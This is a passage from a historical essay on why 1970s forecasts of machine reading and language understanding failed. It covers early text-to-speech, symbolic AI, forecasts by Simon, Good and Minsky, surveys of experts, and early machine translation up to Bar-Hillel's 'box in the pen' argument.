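# Why 1970s predictions of machine reading and understanding failed

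## What was meant by a machine that reads

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, many AI researchers expected computers to master ordinary language within a few years or decades. They expected machines to translate, hold conversations, follow stories and perhaps interpret Shakespeare, but very little of this happened on time. Computational linguists, who study language by writing programs and formal grammars, worked on the same problems. In *The machine in my mind, my mind on the machine*, Benzon (2022) recalls that the two fields were separate but had some overlap by the 1970s, when he was a graduate student in a computational linguistics group at Buffalo, New York.

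Judging the 1970s predictions takes some care, because people used "reading" for at least five abilities: turning print into speech, answering questions about a text, paraphrasing or summarising it, inferring what it leaves unstated, and interpreting it as a literary critic does. Machine reading in the full sense means taking in a text and showing an understanding of it, which requires more than recognising letters or speaking them aloud.

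A very short story shows the differences: "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." *Where did “The baby cried…” come from?* (Joyce, 2024) traced it to a two-year-old named Bernice W, one of 137 children whose stories Evelyn Goodenough Pitcher and Ernst Prelinger collected in the late 1950s. The sociologist Harvey Sacks made it famous in 1972 as an example of how much people understand from a few plain words.

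### Turning print into speech

To speak the story aloud, a program needs pronunciations and some way of phrasing a sentence. *Cognitive Information Processing* (Eden, Allen, Blesser and colleagues, 1973), a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes such a system. The program first looked up each word in a dictionary. If the word was missing, it tried to split it into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, so that "enables" became en, able and s. If that failed too, it applied 400 rules for converting letters to sounds. Further rules assigned stress and adjusted the sounds where morphemes meet, since "picked" should end with a t sound and "cried" with a d. The result then controlled a simulated vocal tract. For whole sentences, the program also needed a grammatical analysis to work out pitch, pauses and timing. The group called its knowledge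 in this area very incomplete and reported a growing need for some analysis of meaning.

None of these steps connects "it" with the baby. A machine could pronounce both sentences correctly without storing who picked up whom.

In September 1974 the Association for Computational Linguistics' newsletter *The Finite String* (1974) reprinted a news story under the headline "Computer at MIT Can Read". Jonathan Allen, who led the work, told the reporter that his group had given the computer about 11,000 "morphs" (roughly, morphemes) and the letter-to-sound rules, and that it could pronounce English words that were new to it. The project had begun as part of an effort to build a machine that would read to the blind. Allen also imagined people telephoning a library and having the computer read information to them. According to the story, he said the computer could "understand" about ten times as many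 words as it had morphs, but in context "understand" has to mean "pronounce".

The headline was true in one sense, since a device that speaks the words on a page is a reading machine in the sense most useful to a blind person. But specialists already treated this work as separate from comprehension. The same newsletter carried the programme of the association's July 1974 meeting, where Sharon Hunnicutt's rules for text-to-speech appeared in a session on speech, while Roger Schank's "Paraphrasing paragraphs" and Charles Rieger's "Understanding by conceptual inference" appeared under discourse and comprehension. Someone who read only the newspaper headline would have missed this distinction. The loose wording also lasted. MIT News' obituary of Allen, *MIT Professor Jonathan Allen dies; developed talking computer in '70s*, credits him with a computer named Morris that could "talk and read".

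Machines made fairly steady progress in reading aloud, and predictions limited to this kind of reading would have been largely accurate. In 1966 Samuel Mason of MIT demonstrated a computer that read print aloud letter by letter, in a television programme that survives on the MIT Alumni Association's page *Reading by Ear*. The MIT Reading Machine followed in 1967, and MIT Technology Review's *Making Machines that Speak Without an Accent* describes it as the first system to scan text and produce continuous speech. Acoustics Today credits Noriko Umeda and colleagues in Japan with the first full text-to-speech system, made in 1968, and dates Raymond Kurzweil's reading machine for the blind to 1976.

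### Answering, restating, inferring, interpreting

Researchers most often tested comprehension by having a program answer questions. In the MIT memo *Infants in Children Stories*, Meyer (1972) defined understanding a story as the ability to answer questions about it. How much the test demands depends on the questions. Suppose the story is "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." A program can answer "Who cried?" by matching the question against the first sentence and returning the missing word. To answer "What did the mommy pick up?", the program must find what "it" stands for. A crude rule, such as taking the last noun of the previous sentence, gives the right answer here, but if the first sentence had been "The baby cried in the crib", the same rule would have given "the crib" as the answer.

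"Why did the mommy pick it up?" is harder again, because the answer is nowhere in the text. *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972) starts from a question of this kind. Janet wants Jack's paints, looks at his picture and tells him that the paints make it look funny. Asked why she said that, a child can see that Janet may be trying to get the paints for herself. Charniak proposed a model that relates the story to background knowledge, and generates and answers important questions of its own as the story proceeds. So a claim that a program "answers questions about stories" means little unless we know who chose the questions.

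A paraphrase gives the same content in other words, for instance "A mother lifted her crying child." Replacing each word with a synonym isn't enough. "Choose" is a synonym of "pick", so a program working word by word could easily produce "The infant wept. The mother chose it up." The program needs some record of what happened that does not depend on the original wording. A summary also requires a judgement about what matters. "A mother comforted her baby" is a good summary of the story, but the text doesn't say that she comforted the baby or that it was hers.

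Both are inferences, which a reader draws by combining the text with what they already know. Sacks tried to state the rules behind some of them. As Joyce explains his account, people who hear "baby" and "mommy" close together take both as members of one family. They also associate certain activities with certain kinds of people, such as crying with babies. Sacks was struck that listeners who had never met one another all heard the same thing. Most listeners would also infer that the mother acted after the crying, and because of it.

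These conclusions are only good guesses. Joyce reports that Robin Lakoff compared the original with a version in which the mommy "ate a salami sandwich", which upsets the expected connection between the sentences. Emanuel Schegloff warned analysts against relying on assumed relationships of this kind at all. If a third sentence had the woman handing the baby back to its own mother, a reader would immediately stop assuming that she was the baby's mother. A program has to be able to do the same. It also has to limit the conclusions it draws. The story equally implies that the baby has lungs and that the mother was not in another city, but no reader bothers to infer either.

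A critic would ask different questions. Pitcher and Prelinger, who subtitled their book *An Analysis of Fantasy*, collected children's stories as evidence of how children see the world and the people around them. Someone reading Bernice's story that way might ask why a two-year-old says "the mommy" rather than "my mommy", or whether a story in which crying brings immediate help is a kind of wish. Good readers could disagree about this indefinitely, and there is no answer key for marking a machine's attempt. Benzon and his teacher David Hays had this kind of reading in mind in 1976 when they imagined Prospero, a program that could read all of Shakespeare.

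The five abilities have no strict order, since a program may be able to paraphrase but not speak, or the reverse. But answering harder questions, writing a decent summary and interpreting a text all depend on inference. Much of the argument about whether machines could read was about whether they could make the right inferences.

### Symbols, facts and memory

Nearly all the language programs of the 1970s belonged to symbolic AI, the approach that builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. A symbol such as BABY is an arbitrary label, and the program would behave identically if XQ7 replaced it everywhere. The symbol affects the program's behavior only through the facts and rules in which the programmer has used it.

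The form in which a program stores such facts is its knowledge representation. For the two-sentence story, a program might hold these two entries:

- CRY (BABY-1)
- PICK-UP (MOTHER-1, BABY-1)

To explain the second entry, the program might use one rule that a mother whose baby cries wants to soothe it, and another that picking up a baby tends to soothe it. Together, they supply a motive. But the first rule applies only if MOTHER-1 is the mother of BABY-1, which isn't stated in the text, so the programmer has to add a third rule along the lines Sacks described. The program then has three rules for a story of eight words, and none of them would help with Janet and the paints.

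A semantic network represents knowledge as a graph in which points stand for concepts and labelled links stand for relations between them. An "is a" link might run from BABY to PERSON, and a "has part" link from PERSON to ARM. To determine whether babies have arms, the program follows the first link to PERSON and finds the answer there, so nobody has to enter the fact separately for babies, mothers and sailors. Ross Quillian's work in the 1960s made the idea well known. The labels do nothing by themselves, so a programmer still has to write procedures that treat "is a" differently from "has part" and allow for exceptions.

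Most of the facts needed to understand a story are common-sense knowledge, which writers leave out because every reader already has it. Babies, for example, cry when something is wrong, can't walk over to their mothers, and often calm down when someone holds them. In symbolic AI, somebody generally had to think of each such fact and type it in, and no one knew how many there were.

Computers also had little memory in which to store facts. Winograd (1973) reports that he wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed about a simulated world of toy blocks, on a PDP-10, a computer that several research laboratories used. A PDP-10 program could address 262,144 words of memory of 36 bits each, a little over one megabyte. At the usual five characters to a word, that is enough for about a quarter of Shakespeare's works. LISP, the programming language of SHRDLU and of most AI work at the time, stores information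 as lists, and on this machine each item in a list took up one word. A fact made of three symbols therefore needed at least three words. The whole memory could have held about 87,000 such facts, but the program, its grammar and its dictionary had to fit in the same space. Discs held more but were far slower. Benzon and Hays remarked in 1976 that existing computers were too small and too awkwardly designed for what they had in mind.

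### Forecasts, aspirations and claims about method

People also made different kinds of statements about the future of these machines. One kind, the dated forecast, names a capability and a time by which it will exist. Benzon admits that in the 1970s he privately believed a Shakespeare-reading system would arrive in about twenty years, which he now calls a standard number for such predictions. No such system existed by the mid-1990s.

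An undated aspiration names a goal without saying when it will be reached. Benzon and Hays expressed one in their published article about the same system, writing that they had no idea how long the work would take. Benzon attributes this caution to Hays, who had seen machine translation lose its funding in the 1960s, partly because its researchers had promised too much. An undated aspiration can go unfulfilled for a century without being false, but it can still mislead readers who assume a date that the writer deliberately left out.

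Claims about method concern the kind of program that will succeed. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, started from the belief that a computer cannot deal reasonably with language unless it has some understanding of the subject under discussion. Neither that belief nor the wider assumption that hand-written symbols and rules would be enough to supply the understanding includes a date. A claim about method can fail even though the capability arrives, if a different method produces it. Benzon points out that GPT-3, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words), rests on artificial neural networks and differs greatly from the symbolic systems of his student days. A forecaster can also be right about the method but wrong about the date by decades.

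Real documents often mix the three. The *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, in which MIT researchers sought money from the Defense Department's research agency, opened with a section headed "Anticipated Milestones" and followed it with sections on common sense and understanding stories. A milestone in a funding proposal is partly a forecast and partly a promise, and applicants have an obvious reason to make it look close. Benzon attributes the overpromising in machine translation partly to the wish for funding, and also to youth, enthusiasm and the fact that nobody yet knew anything about the field.

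### Chronology, 1949 to 1986

- 1949: Warren Weaver, "Translation"
- 1950: Alan Turing, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence"
- 1954: Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration
- 1956: Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence
- 1960: Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages"
- 1966: ALPAC report; Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA
- 1968: Ross Quillian, "Semantic Memory"
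- 1970: Winograd, dissertation on SHRDLU
- 1972: Charniak, children's stories; Roger Schank, conceptual dependency
- 1973: James Lighthill, report on artificial intelligence
- 1974: Marvin Minsky, frames
- 1975: David Rumelhart, story grammar
- 1976: William Benzon and David Hays, Prospero
- 1977: Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*
- 1980: John Searle, Chinese Room
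- 1984: Douglas Lenat, Cyc; "The Dark Ages of AI" panel
- 1986: David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues, *Parallel Distributed Processing*

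## Who predicted machine understanding, and by when

Few of the famous AI predictions of the 1950s and 1960s mention language, apart from forecasts about translation such as Léon Dostert's in 1954. The rest concern intelligence in general, and they bear on reading because a machine as intelligent as an adult would presumably be able to read. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original publications to help the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, judge how much past hype should count against present forecasts. He concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

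### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, told an audience in 1957 that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. He expected their abilities to grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The attribution is certain, because he and Newell published the text in 1958. But the prediction has no deadline, and Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant. A program that attempted every kind of problem and did most of them badly might satisfy the wording.

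Simon gave other forecasts in the same talk a ten-year deadline: a computer would be the world's chess champion, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The chess deadline passed in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

In a more often quoted sentence, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This sets a date of 1980 and defines the machines' abilities very broadly. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because the surrounding passage concerns the division of labour between people and machines, and Simon expected people to keep a good deal of the work. He thought people would have the greatest advantage in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting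 face to face.

The context shows only that Simon did not expect machines to be doing all the work by 1980. He was applying the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, under which each party does the work at which it is relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine reads contracts a hundred times as fast as a clerk but digs ditches only twice as fast as a labourer. A firm with few machines should put them all on contracts and leave the ditches to people. So Simon could consistently believe that people would still have jobs in 1980 and that machines would be technically able to do all of those jobs. He separated the two points himself, opening one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". On this reading, he did predict that machines would be able to do any human job by 1980, and he was wrong.

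I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, revised his forecast several times in print. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that people would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

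In 1962, Good argued from evolution that a baby is the product of billions of years, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from lizard to baby would then mostly take more money, and a little more would produce "the baby Newton", which people could educate and ask to design a better machine. This reasoning works only if whatever took evolution longest is also hardest to engineer. Language presumably arrived in that last million years, so by this logic it would be one of the easy steps.

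In 1965 Good changed to a looser forecast about an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his guess was about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His definitions shifted slightly, but between 1962 and 1970 his expected date became sixteen years later. Even 2004, the latest date in his 1970 range, was too early. The wording of these forecasts is not in doubt, and Good called several of them guesses.

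Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was then 33, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that he was now convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He counted machines that dealt with "ordinary-language expressions" among the first steps already taken.

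If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Although he didn't define a compartment of intellect, and "few" and "substantially" are imprecise, the forecast was still wrong. In the mid-1990s machines played excellent chess, but no program could follow an ordinary novel, hold a conversation on an arbitrary subject or explain why Janet said that the paints made Jack's picture look funny.

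### The Shakespeare machine in *Life* magazine

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much bolder forecast to Minsky, which he denied making. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the journalist Brad Darrach described visiting a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and talking to AI researchers elsewhere. According to Darrach, Minsky said "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to "read Shakespeare", service a car, tell jokes, take part in office politics, and fight. It would then start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers.

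That would set a deadline between 1973 and 1978. Darrach added that many other researchers thought the timetable somewhat wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but that everyone he asked agreed such a machine would come. If the quotation were genuine, it would be a very confident dated forecast of machine reading from a leader of the field.

Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky vehemently denied it and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said it was "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of the heads of the robot project, told McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

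Raphael also disputed the article's opening scene, in which Darrach follows the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour and watches it push a ramp against a platform, drive up the ramp and nudge a block off the top. Raphael said that the laboratory was changing computers throughout the period of Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with suitable equipment and some basic instructions the robot could travel about the Moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to Crevier, it could barely get along a straight corridor.

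This evidence varies in strength. Darrach was careless to get Turing's first name wrong, but careless reporters don't necessarily invent whole paragraphs of speech. Raphael worked in California and could speak about his own laboratory, so his testimony bears on Darrach's general reliability rather than on what Minsky told Darrach. Minsky's denial is direct, although he had an obvious interest in making it. The timing supports him, because he objected when he saw the article in print, years before the forecast could be proved wrong in 1978.

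It isn't clear whether Minsky disowned every word of the quotation or mainly the dates, because in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that he and his colleague John McCarthy believed at the time that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. The forecast Minsky did publish, in 1967, was hardly cautious either, although its timescale of a generation is several times longer than the quotation's three to eight years. Still, the quotation is probably invented or badly distorted, and any use of it as evidence of what Minsky believed should mention the denial.

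The same caution applies to a remark about language in the article. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had that autumn begun a two-year "crash attack" on machine learning, hoping to get a computer to follow nursery rhymes. He quoted Papert as saying that a machine needs a page of instructions before it knows that "when Mary had a little lamb she didn't have it for lunch".

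The rhyme is difficult for a program because "have" can mean own or eat, and "lamb" can mean an animal or its meat. People who hear the rhyme don't notice the second reading, but a program with a dictionary would find both, and would need facts about children, pets and meals to choose between them. Muehlhauser records no denial from Papert, and Charniak's work on children's stories at MIT, finished two years later, dealt with similar problems. So the remark is at least plausible, though Raphael's complaint about imaginary quotations applies to the whole article.

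If it is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with the Shakespeare forecast. Shakespeare wrote more than 100,000 lines, and few are as simple as the first line of a nursery rhyme. Much of what a programmer wrote for one line would help with others, but someone would still have had to write an enormous amount by 1978. Darrach himself described computers as "still in nursery school" in ordinary language, and reported that the robot understood about 100 written words.

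### Caution from Shannon, Pierce, Licklider and McCarthy

Others in and around the field were more cautious, some of them about language in particular. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, wrote in 1963 that machine translation had produced only mediocre results. He thought first-rate translation would require computers to have "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, a formidable step that might take some time and significant innovation. He also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

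Shannon expected remarkable advances in AI within ten or twenty years from heuristic programming, in which rules of thumb guide a program's search for a solution. He expected nothing very spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells over the same period, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. But at a 1961 panel discussion, he had suggested that translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component carried out a simple, easily described function. The networks behind today's language models fit that description quite well, although they run on conventional digital hardware.

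John Pierce of Bell Labs spoke at the same event and was even more sceptical. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was almost completely false because he was judging by the machines of the day. Minsky offered a bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Minsky had named no year, and his bet covered only character recognition.

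In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

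McCarthy gave a similarly wide range in a 1977 article, saying that future progress needed conceptual breakthroughs and that "it'll take five to 500 years". He said it would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. The forecast covers 1982 to 2477, so it is practically impossible to refute. It does show that McCarthy thought the field was short of ideas more than of engineering, and nobody can schedule when new ideas will come.

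McCarthy seems to have been less cautious at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth project had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Muehlhauser therefore guesses that McCarthy began with expectations much like Simon's and Minsky's.

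It is hard to judge from publications how typical these people were. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers make no prediction about how fast the field would progress. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, in which case the surviving forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### Michie's poll of 1972

A survey partly corrects for the bias of relying on published predictions, because it collects dates from people who might never have published one. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie reported a poll taken the year before among 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting progress and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

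One question asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. Michie presented the answers as a graph, and Muehlhauser gives percentages from a table that other researchers published later in 1973:

| Answer | Share | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | to 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Almost certainly wrong |
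| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 | Right about the first 50 years |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short summary of the poll, reports that almost all participants expected human-level systems to take more than twenty years, which conflicts with the 27%. Perhaps most of the 27% chose exactly 20 years and hardly anyone chose less. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scoring, since no such system existed in 1992 either.

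The middle row is less certain because the question did not define adult intelligence. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just as the fifty years ended, and it could converse on almost any subject. It also made elementary mistakes and invented facts, and it could not learn a job over several months as an adult does. Someone with a generous definition might still judge respondents correct if they had a date near 2022 in mind. The case for that judgement would be stronger if the question had been about reading alone, because by then language models could summarise an ordinary news story and answer most questions about it.

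About 59% of the answers were too early, and the largest single group, at 42%, was right. Opinion was much more divided than in *Life*, where fifteen years was supposedly a common estimate. The 42% deserve only limited credit, because their answer could mean 2025 or 2500, and the respondents don't seem to have stated how confident they were.

Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation, and blamed the assumption that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. He wrote that a program might need as much knowledge as the writers of arbitrary texts had in order to remove the ambiguities from those texts. He still thought that complete working models of an intelligent system, "at the most primitive level", were not very far off, but he left the time needed to raise them to near-human performance as a separate question.

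### The Delphi study of 1973

Forecasts about products are easier to check than forecasts about intelligence. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues listed hypothetical AI products and asked experts when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

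The same four researchers described what appears to be the same study in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine. Forty-one AI experts took part over three rounds. A separate workshop, whose members played consultants to an imaginary AI company, judged the products in the article feasible and likely to be available within 15 years. The article gives the dates by which the experts expected prototypes but not commercial products, so the following table shows only their forecasts for the easier of the two goals. The table covers every product in the article that involved language, including two that involved it only in part.

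| Product | State of the art in 1974 | Prototype expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order taker that handles spoken questions about merchandise | About 500 items | About 1980 | Telephone systems with large spoken vocabularies entered commercial use in the 1990s |
| Diagnostician that questions patients | Interactive programs accepted symptoms and test results | About 1980 | Achievable early with fixed questions; free conversation came decades later |
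| Game player that learns a new game as a person would | A separate program for each game | By 1980 | Programs that took rules in a formal language competed from 2005 |
| Robot tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Students could ask unanticipated questions within one subject | Early 1980s | Nothing close before the language models of the 2020s |
| Automated intelligence system that monitors incoming data and draws inferences | People had to select and encode the inputs | Early 1980s | In the early 1990s, programs could pick out facts of preset kinds from news reports |
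| Talking typewriter as accurate as a human typist | 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time | Mid-1980s | Dictation of continuous speech went on sale in 1997; error rates near those of human transcribers came in the 2010s |
| Automated inquiry system | Programs answered questions about particular databases | No date beyond the workshop's 15 years | Depends on the range of questions |

The experts were too early on nearly everything that required broad competence in language. Their forecast for the inquiry system cannot be scored because the article does not describe the system. Michie reported that NASA scientists were already using a program that answered English questions about Moon rocks, so a narrow version existed before the forecast. A system that could answer questions on any subject was about fifty years away.

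The experts expected the tutor and the intelligence system a few years before the talking typewriter, but the typewriter came first by a wide margin. IEEE Spectrum's contributors thought typing from speech was so hard because a computer could not divide continuous speech into words without knowing the structure of the language, and often the meaning. Engineers later got round much of this with statistics. In the later 1980s, an experimental IBM system called Tangora used data on how often one word follows another to take dictation with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, if the speaker paused between words. Such data help a machine choose between words that sound alike, but they were of little use to a program that had to work out what a pupil had misunderstood.

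Firschein and his co-authors acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disagreed with the approach replied half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, but experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so most ratings fell near the middle. The researchers tried to correct for this but doubted that any valid way to do so existed.

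They also knew that a machine would need a great deal of knowledge to understand language. In one of their examples, a car runs over a toy in the driveway, and the speaker complains that "it was your fault", that "it shouldn't have been there", and that it "was nicked and had to be repaved". The first "it" is the accident, the second is the toy and the third is the driveway. To identify the third, a reader needs to know that people repave driveways but not toys. The authors wrote that resolving such references takes an enormous store of knowledge, and that existing programs worked only with limited vocabularies in well-defined, specialised settings. Their robot tutor was to have "an appropriate data base" for its subject, so the experts may have thought that a program confined to one subject would need only a small part of that knowledge.

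## Translation without understanding

Machine translation began with the hope that a computer could translate a text without any knowledge of its subject. In 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener of MIT that when he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself it was "really written in English" but "coded in some strange symbols". Weaver developed this remark into a research proposal in his memorandum *Translation* (1949). Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential publication of the field's early days.

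Someone who enciphers a message applies a fixed procedure to it, and a codebreaker recovers the message by working out that procedure, often from letter frequencies. If translation is decoding, a machine could turn Russian into English by finding regularities in the symbols, without storing anything about what they stand for. Weaver had heard of a mathematician who recovered a Turkish message of about 100 words from a column of five-digit numbers without knowing Turkish or that the message was in Turkish.

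But the mathematician had only deciphered the message. The result was in Turkish, which he couldn't read, and it still had to be translated. Deciphering also recovers a single original text, whereas a Russian article has no English original to recover, and several English versions may be equally good. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical translation scheme to be very promising.

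Weaver proposed a way to handle words with several meanings. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and nobody can tell which from the word alone. He suggested looking at the N words on either side, and argued that a large enough N would make the meaning clear. He knew that a machine couldn't store every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and N set at 2, there are 2,000⁵ five-word sequences, or 32 million billion. He hoped that statistical studies would find a more practical method. He also suggested translating through a structure common to all languages, which nobody had yet discovered. He thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable and was pessimistic about translating literature.

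### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He wanted an experiment more than he wanted further theory. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of reporters and officials.

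In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed how the system worked. Newspapers reported a vocabulary of 250 words, but many of the 250 dictionary entries were stems or endings. Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin included only the vocabulary needed for the sentences they had chosen. Most of these sentences, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes", came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns. About a dozen were on general subjects, and reporters preferred these. None of the sentences in the demonstration was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause.

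Each entry had up to two English equivalents and three code numbers. The first code told the program which rule to apply, and the others were signals for rules that neighbouring entries set off. The six rules were:

1. If the preceding word has a certain code, swap the two words.
2. Choose between two equivalents by a code on the following entry.
3. If the preceding entry has a certain code, take the second equivalent, often a blank. Otherwise take the first and move it in front of the preceding word.
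4. Choose by a code on the preceding entry and keep the order.
5. Choose by a code on the following word, which may mean leaving something out.
6. Copy the first equivalent.

One of the reporters' favourite sentences was "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu". The program processed it as follows:

| Russian entry | English choices | What decided it | Output so far |
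|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Rule 6 | Magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Rule 2: code 222 on the ending -a | Magnitude angle |
| -a | of / blank | Rule 3: no code 23 before it | Magnitude of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Rule 6 | … is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Rule 5: code 25 on the ending of the next word | … the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | Rule 3: no code 23 | … by the relation |
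| dlyin-, -i | length; of / blank | Rules 6 and 3 | … of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of / blank | Rules 6 and 3 | … of arc |
| k | to / for | Rule 2: code 221 on radyius- | … to |
| radyius-, -u | radius; to / blank | Rules 6 and 3: code 23 on k, so blank | … to radius |

The machine chose between "coal" and "angle" from the spelling of the Russian word. Hutchins points out that the two are separate words in Russian, with different endings in this grammatical case, *uglya* and *ugla*. The press thought the machine had picked a meaning from context.

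The verb *yavlyayetsya* was a better test, because it can mean either "appears" or "constitutes". Garvin coded the name Vladimir to select "appears", for the sentence "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and the Russian words for "law" and "understanding" to select "constitutes". A Russian sentence meaning "Vladimir constitutes a danger" would have come out as "Vladimir appears a danger".

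IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) reports that before the programming began, people in Washington who knew no Russian followed the rules by hand and got the right translations. This confirmed that the procedure needed no understanding of Russian, but it didn't show that the procedure would work on sentences its designers had not seen.

In the press release, Dostert also forecast that "five, perhaps three years hence, interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in important ...", which meant some time between 1957 and 1959. He added that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other, and he called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. Ubell (1954) reported in the *New York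 Herald Tribune* that he also predicted machines would read printed Russian without punched cards in "possibly three to five years".

Ubell went further in his article, promising that the machine would eventually choose the right meanings in "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". Hutchins didn't find this in any other newspaper and thinks it was probably Ubell's own idea, so it shouldn't count against Dostert.

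The demonstration brought Georgetown about $400,000 from the Central Intelligence Agency over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million more. The enlarged group studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them. In 1963 Euratom, the European atomic energy body, installed a Georgetown system whose output needed editing. If Dostert meant rough translation of technical texts, his prediction was off by only a few years. But his listeners had heard translations that needed no correction, and machines would not produce that quality for unrestricted technical prose for decades.

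### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had organised the conference that converted Dostert. MIT had hired him in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, the field's first research post. By the end of the decade he thought his colleagues were misleading themselves and their sponsors. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his case on a very short story in which little John looks for his toy box, finds it and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

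Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. The argument then runs:

1. Most languages have different words for the two things, so a translator has to choose.
2. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding words settle the choice.
3. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
4. A computer does not have this knowledge, and nobody can supply it.
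5. Sentences of this kind will turn up at least occasionally in the texts people want translated.
6. So a machine cannot match a qualified human translator unless a person corrects its output.

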